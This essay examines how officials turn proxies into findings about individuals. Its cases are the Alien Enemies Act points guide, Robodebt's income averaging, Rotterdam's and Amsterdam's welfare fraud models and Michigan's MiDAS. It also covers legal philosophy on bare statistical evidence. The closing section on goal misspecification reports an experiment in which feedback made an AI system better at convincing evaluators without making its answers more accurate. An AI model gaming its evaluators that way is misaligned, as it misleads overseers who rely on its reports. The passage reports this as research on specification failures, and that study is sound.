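Other security lists keep people after the reason for listing them has gone. *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (Anwar and Klonowska, 2025) describes a French watchlist of people suspected of radicalisation, which held more than 20,000 names in 2018. Its lowest rank included people whom officials were still assessing, and the authorities kept a person's data for five years after closing the file.

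### The points guide for deporting Venezuelans

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. His administration flew 238 Venezuelans it accused of gang membership to a prison in El Salvador, many of them under the Act. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) set out how officers should decide who belonged to the gang. Officers filled in a form with 20 items in six categories for each Venezuelan aged 14 or over who was not an American citizen or permanent resident.

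| Category | Evidence and points |
|---|---|
| Court outcomes and official documents | Conviction under a law against the gang's activities (10); court records that identify the person as a member (5) |
| Self-admission | Telling an officer, even unwittingly, of being a member or associate (10) |
| Criminal conduct and information | Crime with other members (6); police or intelligence report of membership (4); credible witness or informant (3); detailed press report (2); business with the gang (2) |
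| Documents and communications | Calls with known members about gang business (10); written messages with known members (6); gang rules or membership papers (6); financial transactions with known members or for the gang's crimes (3) |
| Symbolism | Gang tattoos (4); gang insignia or dress (4); social media posts showing gang symbols or activity with known members (2); graffiti (2); hand signs (2) |
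| Association | Frequent close contact with known members (2); group photo with two or more known members (2); living with known members (2) |

Eight points made someone a "validated" member. If someone had six or seven points, or had more but all from symbolism and association, officers had to consult a supervisor and government lawyers before deciding. At least one scoring category had to involve conduct or information from the past five years.

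ASISTA's *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025), a warning to immigration lawyers, points out that someone could easily reach eight points through contact alone. The guide gave six points for written messages with known members, and its wording did not require the messages to concern the gang. ASISTA says that phone calls on any subject counted too, but the guide scored calls only if they concerned the gang's business. A group photo or a shared home added two more points. A woman who lived with her brother, a known member, and texted him about the rent would therefore reach the threshold.

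The extra check for association would not have helped her, because the guide classed messages as "documents and communications". Taking part in a crime with other members earned six points, which was not enough on its own. Someone who had committed such a crime would often score on other items too, but a text message still counted as much as trafficking drugs with other members.

Membership was the legal test under the proclamation, so evidence of affiliation was relevant in a way it is not for most crimes. But the guidance also declared every alien enemy "chargeable with actual hostility or other crime against the public safety". Officials could therefore infer membership from contact and then hostility from membership, without evidence of any hostile act.

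The *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (2025), which a lawyer for the deportees filed in court, includes a Border Patrol note from October 2023. The note lists tattoos of AK-47s, trains and stars on the shoulders as possible signs of gang membership. According to the note, tattoos of clocks and roses, as well as Chicago Bulls clothing, are typical of Venezuelan culture and do not reliably indicate membership.

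An immigration official told the court in March 2025 that agents had carefully vetted each person they identified and had not relied on tattoos or social media posts alone. The guidance required a supervisor to approve every validation and allowed the supervisor to request more information or an interview. These checks could have caught mistakes, but the people identified had no way to contest the result, as the form given to them stated that they had no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review.

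The guide was a checklist whose items and weights were chosen by officials, not estimated from examples by an algorithm. It still used contact as a proxy for membership, much as a learned model could, so this substitution does not require machine learning. Anyone can read a checklist and see that a text message is worth six points. But developers of a learned model at least have a label against which to measure its errors, and the administration published no test of how often eight points identified a real member. Someone validated through contacts could also become a "known member", and people in contact with them would then receive points.

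The courts have dealt mainly with procedure. In April 2025 the Supreme Court held that people facing removal under the Alien Enemies Act must receive notice and a chance to challenge their removal through habeas corpus, the procedure for contesting unlawful detention. In May it extended an emergency order protecting detainees in Texas. Officials had been loading detainees onto buses bound for airports when the justices first intervened, according to Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes On Trump’s Use Of The Alien Enemies Act* (2025).

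On 13 August 2026 the full Fifth Circuit dismissed as moot a challenge to the use of the Act, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). The government had by then deported the three plaintiffs without invoking the Act, and the court did not decide whether using it was lawful. Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* reports that D.C. Circuit judges disagreed in late September over an order requiring the government to facilitate the return of Venezuelans it had deported despite a court's instruction. Neither appeal depended on whether eight points reliably identify a gang member.

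## Welfare fraud scores and the step from a flag to a finding

A welfare agency that suspects overpayments usually compares or scores claimants' data, flags some claims, makes inquiries, decides whether the claimant owes money and then collects it. A flag is only a lead. Because a finding is an official statement about what a particular person earned or concealed during a particular period, somebody has to obtain evidence about that person and period before making one. Australia's Robodebt scheme skipped this step for hundreds of thousands of people.

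### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings claimants declared with the earnings employers reported to the tax office. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department used to review about 20,000 discrepancies a year manually, chosen by the size of the gap and the likelihood of overpayment. Before the department could raise a debt, an officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if the gap remained, asked the employer for details of pay.

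Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, kept the comparison but dropped most of the inquiry. The government planned to review 866,857 gaps from three past financial years. If a claimant didn't explain the gap, the department spread the annual earnings evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, often the whole tax year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from this average and demanded repayment of the difference. The scheme, which used no machine learning, treated the average as a proxy for what the person had earned in a given fortnight.

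Suppose a single woman earns A$1,040 a fortnight for the first half of a tax year, then loses her job and spends the second half on Newstart, Australia's unemployment payment at the time. She correctly declares no income for those months. Under the rules from September 2017, as listed by the website YourLifeChoices, the full payment was A$538.80 a fortnight, and it fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. Her employer reports A$13,520 for the whole year, which averages A$520 a fortnight.

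| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,040 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$520 | A$520 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$538.80 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$304.20 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$234.60 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$3,049.80, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises the bill to A$3,354.78. She owes nothing, because the law based her payment on her earnings in each fortnight and she received exactly what those earnings entitled her to.

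Averaging would have worked for claimants with steady earnings, but few had them. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in an article republished by Austaxpolicy. Among claimants with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a financial year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to 5–10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

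Deanna Amato, a former student, challenged her debt in court. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out how officers arrived at it:

1. The department took her earnings for 2011–12, multiplied them by the share of the year she had spent on benefits and found a gap between the result and what she had declared.
2. In September 2017 it wrote to an address she had left almost three years earlier.
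3. When she did not reply, an officer divided her earnings of A$24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight.
4. The officer checked her file and left two telephone messages.
5. Less than an hour after the second message, the officer decided that she owed A$2,924.28. The department added a penalty of A$291.10.
6. The department took her A$1,709.87 tax refund, and she learned of the debt from her accountant.

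The flag became a finding at step 5, when an officer made the decision under a procedure that did not require any evidence. Under the department's manual, officers who couldn't reach a claimant were to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough to conclude that a debt existed. Nobody had learned anything new about her fortnightly earnings since step 1. Officers also couldn't use the income she had declared at the time unless they could verify it in conversation with her.

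After Amato complained, an officer carried out a quality check, corrected the start date of her payments and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42, still using the average. The department asked her employer and bank for records only after she sued, and the employer answered within a week. The department then found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others.

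Departmental lawyers defended averaging as a last resort for claimants who had been given a chance to supply their own figures. This defence depends on why people did not reply. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and many of the letters concerned payments made years earlier. Some people who did respond confirmed the annual total because it was correct, and were not warned that the department would average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

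Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information available, which was true only if the averaged figures counted as information about each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

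The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government stopped using averaging as the sole proof of a debt in November 2019. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, so the totals do not measure how many debts were false.

A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration for the new settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered and that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.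 The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Even officials with good records cannot always tell which fortnight earnings belong to. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) concerned a casual grocery worker on youth allowance whose weekly payslips did not match his benefit fortnights. He had mistakenly declared his net pay instead of his gross. As TheLawyerMag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* explains, the court held that if officials cannot determine when he earned the money, they must count it in the fortnight in which they are satisfied he received it. He lost his appeal. The rule may put some earnings in the wrong fortnight, but it ties them to an actual payment.

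### Rotterdam's learned score

Rotterdam used a learned model to choose whom to investigate and left the findings to its investigators. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and each year sent about 1,000 of the highest scorers for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code. It also obtained training data without names, which the city had disclosed by accident.

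The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, according to a report republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. It had selected some people for investigation at random, but others because of anonymous tips or as part of themed investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. The labels therefore depended partly on whom officials had chosen to investigate, as arrest labels depend on where police patrol. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in the city's random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age influenced the scores more than any other feature, and younger people scored higher.

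The label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud". Like the British benefits department's label, it covered both deliberate and unintentional violations. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly so that people did not receive the wrong amount for long. The label suits that purpose fairly well, since an honest mistake also leads to a wrong payment, but it doesn't suit an accusation of fraud.

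The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on claimants' appearance. To find out what drove the scores, Lighthouse changed a characteristic for everyone in the data and ran the model again. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when everyone was recorded as struggling with Dutch as when everyone was recorded as proficient. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men with otherwise identical data. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man. Many people's language was recorded as code 0, and the city could not explain what this code meant, though it tended to go with higher scores.

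These experiments show what the model responded to, but not how often it was wrong about each group. Lighthouse did not have the individual labels, so it could not check whether people with higher scores had broken more rules. Even if they had, being young or speaking poor Dutch does not breach the duty to report income. An investigator could use a high score to decide whom to investigate, but not to determine what that person had failed to report.

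In 2021 Rotterdam's court of audit criticised the city's use of algorithms. It named fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to unwanted discrimination, and members of the Dutch parliament asked whether low literacy could bring ethnic background into the model indirectly (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The auditors also concluded that people inside the city administration often did not know how its algorithms worked, according to a letter from the trade union federation FNV (2021). In their case study the auditors found no documentation describing the algorithm. Claimants could not tell whether it had flagged them. The city accepted all the recommendations, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021), and suspended the model that year. It told Lighthouse that it had tried four times to fix the choice of variables.

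### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model with 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers.

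The model learned to reproduce caseworkers' flags by predicting whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label that meant a caseworker thought someone should look further. The city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results differed by nationality:

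| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

A flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right, but non-Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. Both can be true because, as these figures imply, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were "investigation worthy", compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. When groups differ like this, a model that makes errors generally cannot equalise every measure at once. The city chose to equalise the chance of being wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

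In training, developers gave more weight to Western applicants labelled "investigation worthy" and non-Western applicants labelled not worthy, and less to the others. This removed most of the gap between the two groups in tests. But every measure in the table except the share flagged assumes that the staff's judgement was correct. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the 60% would have been too high, and reweighting to improve these measures could not have revealed the error.

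The city used the reweighted model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations mostly increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. Lighthouse thinks the threshold for flagging applications was too low, which the city could have fixed, but found the reversal in bias harder to explain. The city shelved the project in November 2023. The model had not met the project's goals of reducing investigations and clearly improving the hit rate.

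### When claimants had to disprove the flag

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, most of the damage came after the authorities had chosen whom to check. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare. It used a learned model, among other methods, to select parents for investigation, though Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role remains unclear. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model's use of nationality as a variable.

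In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose allowance the tax authority had stopped on the basis of an association proxy: it suspected the childminding agency they used. The parents had to prove their entitlement, often without knowing which document was missing. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court read the law so strictly that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs could lose the whole allowance. A mother who received €10,000 and fell €100 short on her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. Tens of thousands of parents suffered from the authority's approach. A parliamentary inquiry described it as unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

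Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software make findings of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013 and compared claimants' reports with employers' records. If an employer had reported earnings for a quarter, the system could spread them evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual pay over fortnights. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, the system could enter a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

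A state review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement concluded that 93% did not involve fraud, which means the findings had a precision of about 7%. Some of these claimants may still have received too much money, but neither a mismatch in earnings nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of the intent that fraud requires. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for due process violations.

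### The case for scoring claimants

Administrators have a reasonable argument for using scores. Public money is limited, investigators must choose which cases to check first, and if they choose at random, most of the people they investigate will have done nothing wrong. An early check can also spare a claimant a larger repayment later.

In an internal evaluation, Rotterdam found that its model was 50% better than random selection. If this means that 50% more of the people the model selected had broken a rule, its precision was about 31.5%, compared with 21% for random checks.

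| Method | Investigations | Violations found | People investigated who had broken no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1,000 | 210 | 790 |
| Model, same number of investigations | 1,000 | 315 | 685 |
| Model, same number of violations | 667 | 210 | 457 |

Even a weak score could spare many people an investigation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model for Lighthouse, called its performance "essentially random guessing", but the city would investigate 333 fewer people who had broken no rule while finding the same number of violations.

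This benefit disappears if the agency carries out more investigations because the score makes them more productive. With 2,000 investigations at the same precision, 1,370 people who had broken no rule would face one, compared with 790 under the original random checks. In Amsterdam, the number of investigations rose even though the city had planned to reduce it.

The agency also has to confirm that the score works on current claimants by continuing to check some people at random and recording what investigators find. Rotterdam had a random sample, which gave it the 21% figure, but it mixed those cases with cases from tips and themed investigations in its training data. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias.

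The burden on innocent people also depends on how intrusive the investigations are and how often the same person is selected. Some of Rotterdam's investigations were document checks, while others involved home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Selecting 1,000 people from 30,000 at random gives everyone a one in 30 chance each year, but a model that relies on lasting characteristics could select the same blameless person year after year. An agency would therefore need to limit repeat investigations as well as the total.

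Finally, an agency can fairly use a score to decide which claims to investigate first only if it then investigates them. The agency needs evidence of what the claimant did in the period concerned, and it should not count a missed letter as that evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route for people to seek review of automated decisions, but this would help only people who know that a decision has been made, and Amato did not know for almost a year.

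Proper inquiries cost money, and Robodebt's projected savings depended on avoiding them. The Royal Commission thought that the roughly 20,000 files reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the overpaid money. Many of the remaining discrepancies may have been too small to justify the cost of asking an employer for payslips. When an agency has more flags than it can afford to investigate, the lawful course is to take no action on the rest.

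## Whether a very accurate proxy would be enough

Rotterdam's model was right about perhaps a third of the people it flagged, so the city clearly had to investigate before accusing anyone. The need to investigate is less obvious if a score is nearly always right. Suppose a score that uses phone contacts and family ties flags 1,000 men in a district, and 950 of them have taken part in attacks, a precision of 95% measured against the conduct itself. If officials know nothing else about the men, may they treat each of them as someone who took part?

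Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about similar uses of statistical evidence. Such evidence shows that a person belongs to a group in which some fact is common, but it includes nothing connected to that person's own acts.

### Gatecrashers and buses

A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The rest climbed the fence, and the organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who paid. If the organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission, there is a 50.1% chance that he owes it. Civil claims normally succeed if they are more likely than not to be true, so the organisers should apparently win. Most people find this unjust. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, adds that if admission costs $1, the organisers have lost $501 but could collect $1,000 by suing all 1,000 spectators in turn.

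*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. The chance that a given spectator is a gatecrasher is then 99%, but a verdict against him on that basis alone still seems wrong, so the reaction does not depend on a narrow margin.

In another main example, a bus causes harm and the Blue Bus Company runs 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will usually refuse to hold the company liable on that figure alone. Yet they will accept a witness who says the bus was blue, even if such witnesses are right only 70% of the time and the chance of a mistake is therefore the same. Ordinary people react as courts do. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* (Adams, 2023) reports that large majorities of mock jurors would not find a company liable on such figures.

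### What the statistics might lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people want evidence with an appropriate causal link to the fact in dispute. The evidence may be an effect of that fact, as when a witness sees a blue bus because the bus was blue. It may be a cause, such as a party at which the bus company's drivers got drunk. Or the evidence and the fact may share a cause, as when a driver's drunkenness leads to both the accident and a collision with a parked car four blocks away. The company's share of the traffic has no such link to the accident, so on this view it cannot support a verdict.

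Thomson admits that it is hard to say why the link matters, since evidence with it may be less reliable than statistics. She answers that jurors impose a loss on someone through their verdict, so it should not be just luck if they are right. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer they must be that their evidence guarantees the fact.

Contacts can pass this test more easily than market shares can. A man may phone a commander because they are planning an attack, or join an attack because the commander recruited him. But the commander's doctor also phones him, and a count of calls gives no reason to prefer one explanation to another. It is also hard to say which links are appropriate. Suppose that 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody can tell who held back. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, repeats the objection that each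 attacker helped cause the figure of 99, because it would have been 98 without him. But that doesn't seem to make the figure better evidence against him.

Enoch and colleagues ask instead what would have happened if the person had been innocent. They call a belief sensitive if its holder would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets does not know that it has lost until the result comes out, however likely a loss is. Someone who checks the winning number in a newspaper does know, even if misprints make the risk of error just as large. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds of winning would have been the same. Likewise, if a red bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have said that it was blue, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 70% of the buses.

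A score based on family ties and shared addresses fails this test. If a flagged man had never joined an attack but had the same brother, home and friends, his score would have been the same. Phone calls are harder to classify. A man who stayed out of an attack would not have made calls to arrange it, so his score would have been lower, perhaps low enough to keep him off the list. But a doctor's calls to his patients would have continued. High precision does not show that a score is sensitive to conduct, because the score may rely entirely on features that would have been the same if the man had done nothing.

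The philosopher Martin Smith offers a third account, which Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) adopt in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*. In Smith's sense, evidence supports a claim if having that evidence when the claim is false would need more explanation than having it when the claim is true. If a witness says that a bus was blue but it was red, the error needs an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If the evidence is only each company's share of the traffic, no such explanation is needed when the bus turns out to belong to the company with 30%. Officials who flag 1,000 men with 95% precision expect 50 of them to have done nothing, so any one man's innocence needs no special explanation. His innocence would need one if a clear video showed him firing at soldiers.

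Schmidt and colleagues prefer this account because a judge can apply it without already knowing whether the evidence is misleading. If a witness says "blue" but the bus was red, the bus's colour did not cause the testimony, and the testimony was not sensitive to the truth. But a court with no reason to doubt the witness could still properly rely on the testimony. Enoch and colleagues reply that individual evidence can fail their sensitivity test when it is bad, whereas statistical evidence fails it even when it is good. They also doubt that anyone has clearly said what needs explaining.

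### The case for using statistics anyway

Krauss accepts that statistical evidence may lack something that knowledge requires, but denies that courts need knowledge. Krauss argues that trials exist mainly to find out what happened, and that courts make more mistakes when they disregard good evidence. Injured people and future victims of crime then suffer from those mistakes.

Enoch and colleagues largely agree. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. One system convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other doesn't require sensitive evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

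One objection to statistical evidence concerns incentives. A spectator who will lose in court whether or not he pays for admission has less reason to pay. Similarly, a man whom an army will target because of his relatives gains no safety by staying out of the fighting. Chiao replies that the size of this effect depends on whether people know how officials use evidence, and that many people obey the law for moral reasons. This is a fair reply about assault, which most people would avoid without a threat of punishment, but it is less reassuring in a war, where a man may join an armed group partly for protection.

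Courts sometimes rely on statistics. Krauss gives the example of patients harmed by a generic drug who cannot tell which company made their pills. In such cases, some American courts have held each manufacturer liable in proportion to its market share. Courts have also upheld convictions that rest on a DNA match alone. Smith acknowledges that his account would block such convictions. Enoch and Fisher instead argue in *Sense and “Sensitivity”* that jurors infer that the defendant left the sample because that best explains the match, an answer Krauss finds promising.

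A DNA match differs from a contact score. The DNA statistic describes how often a physical trace would match the wrong person, and if someone else had left the blood, the defendant's profile would almost certainly not have matched it. The contact statistic describes how common attacks are among men with similar contacts.

Eyewitnesses also make mistakes, and a score with 95% precision could be far better evidence than a witness. Suppose that 100 men in a crowd of 10,000 are armed, and that a witness who looks at each man judges correctly 80% of the time. She will identify 80 of the armed men and wrongly pick out 1,980 of the others. A man she picks out has about a 4% chance of being armed, so a court that trusted her and rejected the score would make many more mistakes than one that relied on the score.

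A defendant can question a witness about the distance, the light or a grudge, and may find a reason to doubt that particular sighting. A man flagged by a proxy can correct errors in his data, but if the data are right, he can only find separate evidence that he belongs to the 5% of flagged people who are innocent.

Chiao argues that a method can track the truth by being right often over many cases, even if its answer in one particular case would have been the same had the facts been different. A court that convicted all 100 prisoners in the yard would make one mistake, while a court that acquitted them all would let 99 attackers escape punishment. Which outcome is worse depends on how serious each kind of error is. Chiao therefore sees no reason to rule out algorithms in principle, since greater accuracy always counts in favour of a tool, even when other considerations outweigh it.

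How well a rule seems to work also depends on who is counted. Among the prisoners, a rule that convicts everyone in the yard has a false alarm rate of 100%, because it convicts the only innocent man. If the count includes 9,900 townspeople who were elsewhere, the rate falls to about 0.01%. An agency could therefore report a tiny false alarm rate across a whole country even if its score could not distinguish fighters from their brothers. Chiao accepts that clearing people nobody suspected should not count in a rule's favor.

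Insisting on individual evidence can also protect officials. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man whom a Georgia court had sentenced to death presented a study showing that killers of white victims were much more likely to receive that sentence. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four, because the study did not show that anyone had discriminated against him personally.

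Chiao makes a good case against a complete ban, but the long-run number of errors may not be all that matters to the person on trial. Adams argues that people have a right to security, under which a state that puts someone's interests at risk must guard against wrongfully harming that person. On this view, a state violates the right if it convicts on group statistics alone, though Adams accepts the same statistics as support for other evidence.

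### Predictors that people can avoid

Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, starts from fairness rather than knowledge. She interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Some people's crimes do not justify extra costs for others who resemble them. She would allow a predictor in criminal law only under three conditions:

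- People can control whether it applies to them.
- They can find out that officials use it, and roughly how.
- Any extra burden that people cannot avoid brings greater benefits to those same people.

These conditions exclude age, sex, race, neighbourhood, income, earlier police contact and the number of a person's acquaintances who have arrest records. Chicago's first model, which counted co-arrest links to homicide victims, would probably fail them. But Jorgensen thinks that joining a violent organisation, such as the far-right Proud Boys, or buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertiliser could be acceptable predictors. People can choose not to do these things, and both are strongly connected to violence.

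People do not choose their brothers, and a doctor cannot easily refuse patients because of their politics. A man could stop phoning his brother, but Jorgensen also warns against penalising private behaviour merely because people can control it. Her second condition excludes learned models that rely on surprising correlations, since people cannot avoid a pattern that nobody knew about until the software found it.

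Jorgensen's proposal would protect people with unwanted contacts better than a general ban on statistics, which would treat a group someone chose to join the same as a family they were born into. But it sets conditions for fair treatment and does not establish what anyone did, since someone who freely joined a violent organisation may never have attacked anybody. She also doubts that the predictors left after these exclusions would be accurate enough to justify using them for street crime.

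### *State v. Loomis*

A judge in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because COMPAS had rated him a high risk. Prosecutors had accused him of taking part in a drive-by shooting, but he admitted only two lesser charges. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to an individual sentence because it described people like him rather than him in particular.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted Loomis's description of his COMPAS score. The court wrote that COMPAS "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend" but compares the offender with a similar group. It still upheld his sentence because the judge had other information about him. It also said judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be.

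Schmidt and colleagues doubt that other information solves the problem. A judge may give too much weight to a score that looks objective, and cannot check how the software produced it because the method is a trade secret. They argue that a harsher sentence needs individual evidence, just as a conviction does. If a man with a high score never offends again, nothing abnormal has happened. They contrast the score with the testimony of a mother who has watched for years as her son took harder drugs and got into more trouble. If he suddenly stopped, people would look for a reason, such as a new relationship.

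The mother's forecast might be less accurate than the score, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that individual evidence can be unreliable. Their argument is also weaker for forecasts than for past acts. Chiao points out that some legal questions are about probability itself. At a bail hearing, for example, the state has to show only a raised risk that the defendant will flee or offend. Group statistics are relevant evidence there, and a more obvious objection to COMPAS is that it is right only about 65% of the time.

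That defence does not work for a claim about what someone has already done. A high score for future offending could not have shown that Loomis took part in the shooting, even if COMPAS had been right 95% of the time.

### Punishment, war and benefits

The more harm officials would do by acting wrongly, the higher the probability they need before acting, as with the threshold for a flag. These figures apply if officials' only aim is to minimise the total harm from mistakes.

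| How bad acting wrongly is, compared with wrongly doing nothing | Chance needed before acting |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 times as bad | 91% |
| 19 times as bad | 95% |
| 100 times as bad | 99% |

Lawyers who put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt often choose 90–95%. In a survey of judges that Thomson cites, almost a third equated it with certainty and the rest chose 95% or less. A contact score with 95% precision would therefore meet many judges' numerical standard for a criminal conviction. Anyone who still objects to convicting on it needs a reason besides the risk of error, such as those proposed by Thomson, Enoch and colleagues, or Smith. However, a court can usually wait while prosecutors who have only a score look for more evidence.

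Soldiers need less certainty than a jury and may have to decide in seconds. Waiting can get people killed, so refusing to rely on probabilities is harder to defend in war than in court. But killing is irreversible, and the target gets no hearing.

The precision figure may also be for the wrong period. If 950 of the 1,000 flagged men once took part in attacks but only 600 still have a combat role, the list's precision for the Red Cross test of membership is 60%.

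For benefits, 95% is far above the usual civil standard, and the kind of decision matters more than the number. Approving a payment because of a score risks some public money, but stopping one may leave someone unable to pay the rent. A quick appeal reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. Agencies can also often get direct evidence, such as payslips from an employer, whereas the courts in Krauss's drug cases relied on market shares because patients could not find out who had made their pills.

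### Where the rival views agree

Krauss and Chiao defend statistical evidence because it can make decisions more accurate. Their arguments do not support acting on a score that is 95% accurate about a different label, such as membership in the town of 10,000.

When a list of flagged men has an average precision of 95%, some of the men on it can have a much lower chance of having taken part. The list might contain 800 men with a 99% chance and 200 with a 79% chance. If the agency could tell the two groups apart, someone who thinks a 95% chance is enough would have no reason to act against the 200.

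Critics of statistical evidence want evidence about the person's own acts, and its defenders want officials to consider all the relevant evidence. Neither side therefore supports officials who could easily check what a flagged man did but do not. If checks on the 1,000 men cleared 40 of the 50 who had done nothing and none of the others, the list's precision would rise from 95% to 99%.

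## How alignment research on specification describes the gap

Alignment researchers distinguish two ways an AI system can end up pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Both occur in searches for people who did a particular thing.

In goal misspecification, the stated objective is the wrong one. The safety report cites an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, without making its answers more accurate. A model that predicts re-arrest for a judge who wants to know about reoffending has the same fault, and would still have it if it predicted re-arrest perfectly.

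In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is right on every training case, but more than one rule fits those cases and the system learns the wrong one. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), a misgeneralising system scores badly on its stated objective in new situations, while a misspecified system still scores well. Developers can therefore tell the two faults apart by testing the model on new cases labelled by the same rule as before. The classifier in the town of 10,000, which learned to predict membership, would still identify members without error, so the fault is in its label.

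Accurate records do not prevent misspecification, as Caruana's pneumonia data showed. Tal adds the example of skin cancer, which doctors in the United States typically diagnose at a later stage in Black patients. Even completely accurate biopsy records may therefore include too few of these patients' early cancers.

When a model treats groups unequally, developers often retrain it with a penalty for the disparity. Coston argues that a failure of validity calls for more, because developers must reconsider their choice of problem and ask whether the data can support the prediction at all.

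### A coin at the end of the level

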